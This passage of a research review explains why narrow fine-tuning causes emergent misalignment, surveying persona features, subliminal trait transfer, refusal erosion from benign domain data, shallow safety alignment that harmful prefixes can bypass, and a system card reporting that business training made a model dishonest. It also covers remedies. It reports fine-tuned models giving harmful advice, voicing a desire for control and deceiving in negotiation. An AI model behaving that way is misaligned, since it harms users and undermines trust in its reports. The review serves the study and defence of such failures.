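The best-known explanation for these results applies the selection account of fine-tuning, in which each training example is evidence about who is writing. Flawed answers make it more likely that the writer is malicious, careless or sarcastic, and such writers also behave badly on other subjects. Marks and colleagues put the idea as a question: "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" This accounts for the bird names, since someone who uses them probably lives in the 19th century, and for the teaching control, since an honest teacher might well write insecure code for a class.

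Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity. The search went like this:

1. Train the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it processes pretraining text.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same test questions, and find the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most.
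3. *Steer* the models with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction, v, to the internal activity, h, so that h′ = h + sv. A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it.
4. Keep the features that make the original model misaligned when strengthened and the fine-tuned models less misaligned when weakened.
5. Look at which texts activate those features most.

The most powerful of the ten features they kept was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. The toxic persona feature alone separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

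In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text connected with these features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

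Emergent misalignment seems to involve weaker helpful features as well as stronger bad ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the original study, examined the features whose activity fell most after fine-tuning. Restoring some of them moved misaligned models back towards normal behaviour, but weakening many of the same features in the original model did little to make it misaligned.

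A reinforcement learning experiment provides further evidence that the character exists before fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers, it also became misaligned. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to personas such as a "bad boy". A reward probably contains too little information to specify a whole new character.

### A general solution that is easier to learn

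The persona account explains which behaviours go together, but it doesn't fully explain why training changes all of them. A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the training data just as well by learning to give bad advice only about medicine. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn the broad solution because it is easier to reach. They found that it was more stable than the narrow one and had a lower loss.

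Here is an invented example of how that could happen. Suppose training needs to raise a model's score for harmful answers to medical questions by 3. It can change two weights, G and M, which both start at zero. G affects every question, while M affects only medical ones. The model already represents "harmful answer" strongly, and "harmful answer about medicine" only weakly:

score on a medical question = G + 0.3M

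score on any other question = G

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the medical score, so it stops at about G = 2.75 and M = 0.83. The medical score has risen by 3 and the score on every other question by 2.75. Raising M alone could have produced the same medical score, but M would have had to reach 10. Training doesn't lower G again because the data contains no questions on other subjects.

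Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate again to move the model out of its current solution. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well but behaved much better on other subjects. This is only modest evidence that the narrow solution is hard to reach, because all the schedules used the same data and the same loss, and neither favoured a narrow solution.

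### Overlap between prompts

A third explanation is that changing the model's response to one prompt also changes its responses to other prompts that it represents in a similar way, as in the kernel view of fine-tuning. This explanation doesn't require a character or a competition between solutions.

Zhang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, both on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The activity had shifted in similar directions for both. The shifts tended to be more similar for test questions whose activity before fine-tuning overlapped more with that of the training prompts.

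Part of the damage could be predicted before the narrow training. A simple statistical model, given only the language model's activity on each test question before that training, explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the later answers were. This is evidence that broad misalignment is uneven and that some of the unevenness comes from the language model's starting point. Other causes include the training data, since different datasets affected different questions.

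### Tests that separate the explanations

The three explanations can all be partly true. A villainous character could be the easy general solution, and overlapping representations could be how it spreads to other subjects. But the explanations emphasise different causes and lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why the change spreads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Each answer is evidence about who is writing | The same answer does less harm if the prompt gives an innocent reason for it, and bad answers on several subjects do more harm than the same number on one |
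| Easier general solution | "Give bad advice" takes a smaller change than "give bad medical advice" | Training stays narrow only under extra pressure, and the narrow solution fits less well or is less stable |
| Overlapping representations | Similar prompts share the same internal activity | Questions that resemble the training prompts change most |

Nadaf tested both predictions of the persona account on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The account predicts that insecure code will have different effects when the request is ordinary and when it is educational, and at the first training step it did. The ordinary version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions, by about 7% of the push the two versions shared. After 375 steps, however, the models' answers didn't follow the prediction. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on the ordinary version,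 and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational one. These rates are low, but the result suggests that the original control experiment's result may not hold for every model.

To test the other prediction, Nadaf spread the same amount of bad data over four domains instead of one. As the persona account predicts, this raised the probability of misaligned answers more than training four separate LoRAs and adding them together did. But the added LoRAs had the larger effect when the measure also included the rise in the probability of good answers. In the model's own answers, the misalignment rate was 26.9% with four domains and averaged 15.4% with one, a difference that could have been chance. This test therefore gives the persona account only weak support.

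A more direct experiment removed the supposed character during training. To find it, Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice before fine-tuning, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Subtracting the model's internal activity in one case from the other gave directions in that activity that depended on who was speaking. These directions were similar in four unrelated domains. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the character directions to a model that had not been trained on bad advice produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

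These results show that the structure existed before the model was trained on the bad data. With the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the results don't show that anyone can remove the broad effect and keep the narrow one. The model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless speaker on any subject. Nadaf started from a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the character came from pretraining.

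Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on malicious advice with training on merely incorrect advice. For the malicious advice, they had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and cars from the OpenAI study as an "evil assistant". Training on these answers made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B strongly misaligned but hardly changed their MMLU scores. Training on the incorrect advice lowered the MMLU scores and caused almost no misalignment. This is evidence against damaged knowledge as the cause, since the models whose scores fell more were less misaligned.

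This is good evidence against the damaged-knowledge explanation, but weaker evidence that character explains the original effect, because it is not very surprising that training on openly malicious answers about health produces malicious answers on other subjects. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also conflicts with what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o using advice from the same collection. The models, training settings and judges all differed, and nobody has yet established which difference mattered.

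Persona selection also seems to predict that a misaligned model will act like a consistent person. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked narrowly fine-tuned models each of 175 questions several times. The questions were chosen so that ambiguity or indifference couldn't easily explain a contradiction. The models often contradicted themselves, and some confused their own identity with someone else's. These results count against the idea that the training installs a single, coherent misaligned character, but they don't refute the persona account, because a mixture of several characters could produce different answers on different attempts.

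A single general direction from good to bad can't by itself explain why misaligned models misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Domingues and colleagues also note that researchers have tested each explanation on a different combination of models, data and training methods, so we can't tell from the existing results which is right.

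### Subliminal learning

All three explanations assume that something in the training examples is visibly connected to the behaviour that spreads. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case where no such connection was apparent. They called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the usual procedure:

1. Give a *teacher* model a trait, for example with the instruction "You love cats".
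2. Have it continue lists of numbers.
3. Throw away any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a *student* model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Harmful traits can spread the same way. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) takes its title from an answer in this line of research, in which the training data contained no references to violence.

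Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Call these weights θ₀. The teacher's weights are θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one training step to match the teacher's output on some inputs. As before, g(x) lists how much the output on x changes when each weight moves slightly. For small changes and a squared-error loss,

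student's step = η Σ g(x) × (g(x) · d)

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

(student's step) · d = η Σ (g(x) · d)²

Because a sum of squares can't be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about, and usually points partly towards it. If the student starts from different weights, d describes a change to another network, and the formula no longer gives a sum of squares.

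Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that transfer requires shared starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues for this requirement. It argues that the teacher encodes a trait in number patterns almost arbitrarily, and that only a network with nearly the same internal structure can recover the trait from them.

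Newer experiments show that shared weights help a great deal but aren't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small open models whose developers had trained several versions with different starting weights or data. The researchers trained thousands of students with various settings and compared each with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The table shows how many students chose the target animal with a higher probability than every control, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

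| Models | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo | Same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not pretraining data | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

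Here "starting weights" means the random weights from which pretraining began, and "same model" means the teacher and student came from the same finished base model. Sharing a base model therefore matters much more than sharing starting weights. Some transfer even occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different designs.

The frequency of each number carried part of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher produced each number, then built new lists with the same frequencies but otherwise random numbers. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. So the data contained a visible trace of the trait, although no human reader would connect number frequencies with a love of elephants. They also found transfer with ordinary full fine-tuning, which contradicts the claim that subliminal learning is only a by-product of LoRA. All these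 results come from models of about a billion parameters or fewer and concern preferences for animals and similar things, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial models.

Subliminal learning could explain some of the misalignment in the bad-advice experiments. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong answers that GPT-4o had written, so misalignment could have spread through hidden patterns in those answers as well as through the advice itself. Their RL result makes this unlikely to explain all of it, because there the model wrote its own answers and received only a reward. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by using chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers caused a smaller amount. The second result is hard to explain by bad advice and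 suggests that ordinary human text can also weaken an assistant's behaviour.

If a hospital uses a language model to write training examples, removing harmful sentences may not be enough. It also matters which model wrote the examples and whether it shares a base model with the one being trained. On-policy distillation doesn't avoid the problem, even though the student (the model being trained) writes the training text. When Tang and colleagues used this method, preferences spread to the student more consistently and with less training than they did through lists of numbers. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts.

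## Does ordinary domain data weaken a model's safety?

Correct, harmless training data can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Early experiments suggested that this was a general rule, but in newer ones some models become much less safe, others hardly change, and a few seem to get safer. Most of this research measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. That is a narrower question than whether the model becomes broadly misaligned, which can happen when the training data is flawed.

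### The first experiments

Most later work starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating, before fine-tuning and after one pass through the data.

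| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Safety fell most consistently on requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally reduced safety further, while extra passes through the data didn't necessarily do so.

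Both models are now old, and the Alpaca and Dolly datasets aren't really domain data. They train a model to answer whatever it is asked, which may weaken refusals more than training on a set of discharge letters would.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two newer models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on about 14,600 examples from each of the same two collections. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which set the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. After training on either collection, both models fulfilled substantially more of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard refusal test.

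This evidence is weaker than it seems because the paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the base versions. If the team used those, the models had little safety training to lose, and much of the increase may come from learning to follow instructions of any kind.

The team also kept the datasets' questions but had the Llama model write its own answers. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage than fine-tuning on the original answers, and with the Dolly questions the model became slightly safer after one pass. So most of the harm came from the new content in the answers, and little from the mechanics of LoRA. This fits the evidence that on-policy data causes less forgetting. But if this was a base model, its own answers wouldn't have taught it much about following instructions either.

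OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became safer after training on the same collections. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds its own protections during fine-tuning or when the finished model runs, so we can learn little from this result about the effect of the data.

### Medical, legal and financial data

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, tested data much closer to what a hospital or law firm would use. The healthcare set had 9,502 questions from medical exams and research abstracts. The legal set had 15,000 examples about court holdings and contract clauses, and the finance set had 15,000 financial questions and news sentences. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that each model didn't refuse, averaged over three seeds.

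| Model | Before | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

The share of requests answered rises by 3.8 percentage points on average. The largest rise is hard to dismiss, since Gemma went from answering 3 of the 200 requests to about 24. The Llama model's answers changed on three or four requests after legal training, which is less than the typical difference between seeds. A third model, TinyLlama 1B, refused none of the requests even before training, so training could not reduce its refusals.

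These figures count answers without a refusal, and some of those answers may not have helped anyone commit a crime. Paramkusham's program searched for any of 24 refusal phrases near the start of each answer and didn't check whether the rest was harmful.

Healthcare training also harmed Gemma in a way that a refusal test would not detect. Its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, fell from 53.1% to 46.2%. The Llama model's score rose by about 2 points after legal or financial training.

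### The same data in different languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of the training data affects safety. They generated 1,000 harmless English examples, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six small models on each version. The table shows, for three of these models, how many of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench they fulfilled when asked in English.

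| Model | Before | English data | Portuguese data | Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

A thousand harmless examples were therefore enough to more than double Gemma's rate. The Qwen model's improvement is less encouraging than it looks, because the model also became less likely to follow harmless instructions. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damaged it.

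The training settings account for part of the effect. The constant that scales LoRA's correction was 8 in these runs. With a constant of 2, the Gemma model trained on English data fulfilled 44.1% of the harmful requests instead of 65.5%, and the Llama model fulfilled 35.0%, almost the same share as before training.

Testing safety only in English can also miss the problem. Training in English hardly changed the safety of a larger, 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Training it in Portuguese instead made it somewhat safer in English, but in Portuguese it fulfilled four times as many harmful requests as the original model.

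A smaller check used the gentler setting on models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B became more willing to fulfil harmful requests in English, while two Qwen models became less willing. Size alone doesn't seem to determine the outcome, although all of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Models that recover or improve

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They argue that safety researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas a developer would keep whichever version did best at the task. So they trained four models for up to five passes over the data, on tasks whose answers a program could check, and picked the most accurate version each time. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to spot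 unsafe text, classified the answers to 1,840 harmful requests. The table shows the share it labelled unsafe.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School maths problems | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
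| Multiple-choice school science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |

Excluding the last row, both 8-billion-parameter models finished within 3 points of their starting scores. The smallest model got worse on every dataset, but Qwen3 4B, which started much less safe than the others, improved a lot.

The two very high figures in the last row are mostly measurement error. That dataset taught the models to answer with a single letter, and the Qwen models began to answer harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a reply of "C" to a question about making a bomb gives the user no help. Models that reply this way have lost the ability to hold a conversation.

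Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse during the first pass or two and then recovered, but they don't know why. If the pattern is common, studies that train for only one pass will tend to measure models when they are near their least safe. However, Fraser and colleagues found that the damage stayed level or grew over five passes. A recovery can also be misleading. When Hawkins and colleagues trained their models for five passes, the rate of harmful answers often fell to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly.

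### How noisy are safety tests?

Changing only the random seed used in fine-tuning can noticeably change how many harmful requests a model fulfills. In the largest difference Fraser and colleagues found, a Llama model trained on Dolly fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Even a single trained model gives different scores on repeated tests if it picks its tokens at random. One of their models responded to a racist request with a reprimand on one attempt and fulfilled it on another.

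The measured effect on safety also depends on the test. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests from the BeaverTails dataset.

Safety judges can give conflicting results because they measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which detects unsafe content, with the SORRY-Bench judge, which checks whether the model did what the user asked. As Llama 3.2 1B trained on Alpaca for longer, the share of unsafe answers fell but the share of requests it fulfilled rose. Both results could be correct, because a model can comply with a harmful request and still write something harmless.

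In the first version of the domain study, Paramkusham reported that legal training had raised the Llama model's rate of missing refusals from 13% to 70%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model had started to write them with a curly one. With this error corrected, the increase was from 8.5% to 10.2%. Reading a few dozen of the answers would probably have revealed the mistake.

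Noise doesn't explain every change, though. Gemma 3 1B's rate of harmful answers more than doubled on average over three seeds, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose nearly sixfold after training on Alpaca. But changes of a few points, in either direction, need repeated runs and more than one test before anyone should believe them.

### A refusal depends on its first few words

Developers teach models to refuse using little data compared with pretraining. Qi and colleagues (2023) put the amount at thousands or millions of examples. Even a million examples of 500 tokens each would be less than 0.01% of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. Du and colleagues also found that the mechanism for refusing is largely new in the post-trained model. Because models learn to refuse late and from little data, this behavior may be easy to disturb.

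*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, proposes a more specific weakness. Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base version, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by teaching little more than the opening.

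Conversely, when the team started the chat model's answer with several tokens of a harmful one, the model went on to give a harmful answer more than half the time. The chat model's token probabilities differed from the base model's mostly at the beginning of an answer.

Some invented numbers show why this makes a model fragile. Let r be the probability that an answer opens with a refusal, and h the probability that it is harmful if it doesn't:

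rate of harmful answers = (1 − r) × h

If r is 99% and h is 80%, the model gives a harmful answer 0.8% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers r to 80% without changing h, the rate rises to 16%. Ordinary training data could easily have this effect, because nearly every example opens by answering the question instead of apologizing.

The direct evidence comes from harmful data, however. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. Harmless data probably changes these same probabilities to a lesser degree, but this experiment didn't test that.

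Safety training also doesn't have to be so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the text of unsafe answers between their 20th and 100th tokens. Standard preference training scored 3.3, and a version that presented the training examples in planned stages scored 9.0. Most of the models in the fine-tuning experiments probably had training closer to the standard kind.

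### Drifting back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a broader explanation. They treat a model as a program that compresses all its training data with limited capacity. When new data arrives, the model has to give something up, and it loses least overall by sacrificing its fit to the smallest dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same pull:

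size of dataset × change in the model's distance from it ≈ the same for every dataset

Olmo 3's pretraining data was about 130 times the size of its post-training data. If the rule applied exactly, a little extra training would move the model about 130 times as far from its post-training data as from its pretraining data, measured by KL divergence. The model would seem to drift back towards its behaviour as a base model, a tendency Ji and colleagues call *elasticity*.

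*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this idea and argues that some examples cause much more drift than others. Examples cause the most drift when their answers differ most from what the model would have written, because they produce the largest gradients. That would help explain why models fine-tuned on their own answers stay safer.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the theory. The theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, and the order matters. Ji and colleagues showed models reverting towards their base versions by training them directly against their safety data, which a hospital wouldn't do. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also often found that models recovered safety with more passes through the data, whereas a steady pull towards the base version should make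 them less safe.

### Overlap between domain and safety updates

Domain training might also weaken refusals simply because both depend on some of the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ. As in the kernel view of fine-tuning, the effect on some other behaviour is roughly a dot product:

change in the refusal score for request x ≈ g(x) · Δθ

Here g(x) is the gradient of the model's tendency to refuse x. If the domain update is orthogonal to g(x), that tendency stays the same. If the two overlap, it can decrease or increase, so the same dataset could make one model less safe and another safer. This explains the mixed results more naturally than either of the other explanations.

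The evidence that safety and ordinary training affect the same directions in a model's weights is still indirect. Hawkins and colleagues cite a proposal that safety training occupies a small set of directions, which ordinary training easily disturbs. Paramkusham cites a finding that safety directions can't be cleanly separated from those for general ability. If that finding is right, keeping domain training away from a few "safety weights" can't protect refusals perfectly.

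Hawkins and colleagues looked for a related pattern in the models' internal activity by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In the two Llama models, the smallest shifts went with the largest increases in harmful answers. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, small shifts went with more refusals. English data moved the direction furthest in five of the six models, yet often changed their refusal rates the least. So the size of the shift is a poor guide to the damage. Which way the model moves probably matters more, and that seems to depend on how its developer originally trained it.

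### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Almost all of this evidence concerns small models and refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a large commercial model released in May 2026, describes a different side effect. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, on business skills and on resisting other AI agents that try to cheat or manipulate it. Both are sensible to teach a model that may buy and negotiate on a customer's behalf, but Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

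A simulation called Vending-Bench 2 gives some idea of the downside. The model gets $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, manage stock and set prices. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, found no clear cases of Opus 4.8 behaving in the worrying ways that earlier system cards had described. But the new model was easier to scam and got worse deals from other agents. Anthropic attributes the model's lower earnings to these weaknesses.

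Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed most of that gap in practice. Anthropic doesn't link this weakness to the missing training, but less practice against hostile agents could plausibly have contributed, in which case removing the training weakened one part of the model's safety while improving another.

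The case is valuable because Anthropic can see its training data and outside researchers can't, but it is only one comparison between two models that differ in other ways. Anthropic hasn't said how much of this training Opus 4.7 received, and the system card doesn't report a test of Opus 4.8 with this training put back and nothing else changed. The missing training also doesn't obviously explain why Opus 4.8 earned less at the higher effort setting, while Opus 4.7 earned more.

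The system card doesn't explain how business training led to dishonesty. One possible explanation is that a buyer who falsely claims to have a cheaper offer elsewhere will often get a discount, so a model rewarded for profit could learn to make false claims and then make them in other situations. In that case, the business skill would partly consist of dishonesty, and removing a few bad examples wouldn't separate the two. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves the model's business ability while keeping its behaviour ethical.

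## Which training methods add domain knowledge with fewer side effects?

Anthropic dealt with the side effects of business training by leaving that training out of its next model. A hospital can't leave out medical training if it needs a model to learn the hospital's own material. It can keep facts that may change in a database for the model to retrieve, and it can fine-tune at a low learning rate. If that isn't enough, it can mix other data into the training set, limit how much fine-tuning changes the model, or repair the model afterwards.

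### Mixing in safety examples and general data

An early remedy was to add examples of the behaviour that training might weaken. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, then fine-tuned base models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, usually a refusal. Without these examples, the smaller Llama model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or about 2% to 5% of the mixture, made its answers much less harmful and hardly changed its benchmark scores.

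Increasing the number of safety examples to 2,000 made the model refuse more than half of 50 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" This would be a serious fault in a hospital, where doctors regularly ask about overdoses and poisons. Safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected less against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") than examples written as instructions did.

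Bianchi and colleagues started from base models, which had no safety training to lose. Their experiment is good evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, but weaker evidence that the same number would preserve refusals in an assistant that already has safety training.

Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a fine-tuning service, tested mixing on Qwen3-8B, a model already trained as an assistant. Its *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes an attempt to teach the model the company's internal documents by continuing to train it on mixtures of documents and chat. For the chat data, the company had Qwen3-8B answer prompts from a public collection.

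Training on documents alone raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 43%, but lowered its IFEval score for following instructions from 85% to 45%. When chat data made up 30% of the mixture, the IFEval score fell only to 79%, but the knowledge score reached 36%. No mixture kept the original IFEval score. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still got worse at following instructions.

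### Penalising distance from the original model

A developer can also discourage unwanted changes directly, by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on the domain data + β × KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting β to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, while a very large β prevents the model from learning anything that changes its answers on the prompts where the developer measures the KL.

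Mixing in the original model's own answers has much the same effect. If the answers y come from π₀, the average SFT loss on them is

average of −ln π(y) = H(π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)

H(π₀) measures how varied the original model's answers are. Training can't change H(π₀), so the only way to lower this loss is to lower the KL. This probably explains why Thinking Machines Lab got better results with chat answers from Qwen3-8B than from the larger Qwen3-32B, whose answers train the model to imitate a different one.

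The formula holds only on average over many answers. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unedited answers, where the KL starts at zero, its IFEval score still fell. According to the company, each small batch differs slightly from the average, so every step moves the weights a little. The training answers then no longer match what the model would write, and the errors build up.

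Evidence on explicit penalties is mixed. A penalty prevented most of the damage to old facts in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues but made little difference in most of the RL runs by Chen and colleagues. For refusals, Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a penalty that is strongest on the first few tokens of an answer, which safety training changes most.

### On-policy distillation

Thinking Machines Lab got most of the lost behaviour back with a second round of training, this time using on-policy distillation. The teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, from before it learned the documents. The method works like this:

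1. Give the domain-trained model, the student, a general chat prompt and let it write an answer.
2. Run the teacher over that answer to find the probability it would have given each token.
3. Give each token an advantage of ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. Update the student as in RL, so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.
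5. Repeat with new answers from the updated student.

If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 20%, the advantage is ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, so training makes the token less likely. If the student gives it 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is about +1.4. Once the two models agree, every advantage is zero and the student stops changing. SFT on a model's own answers never settles like this, because every batch still changes the weights.

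| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The knowledge score rose by 5 points even though the distillation prompts were unrelated to the company. The model may already have learned some facts that it couldn't state properly until it got better at following instructions.

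Distillation can pass on a teacher's hidden preferences, but this is mostly an advantage when the teacher is the original model, because the developer wants its old behaviour back. However, Thinking Machines Lab tested the method on only one 8-billion-parameter model and one company's documents, and it measured instruction-following, not refusals. A hospital could add harmful requests to the distillation prompts so that the student learns from the original model's refusals, but Thinking Machines Lab didn't try this.

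Larger projects use on-policy distillation to add abilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialist teachers. The method also takes less compute than RL. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Qwen's developers, whose model scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation and 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of RL.

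### Self-distillation

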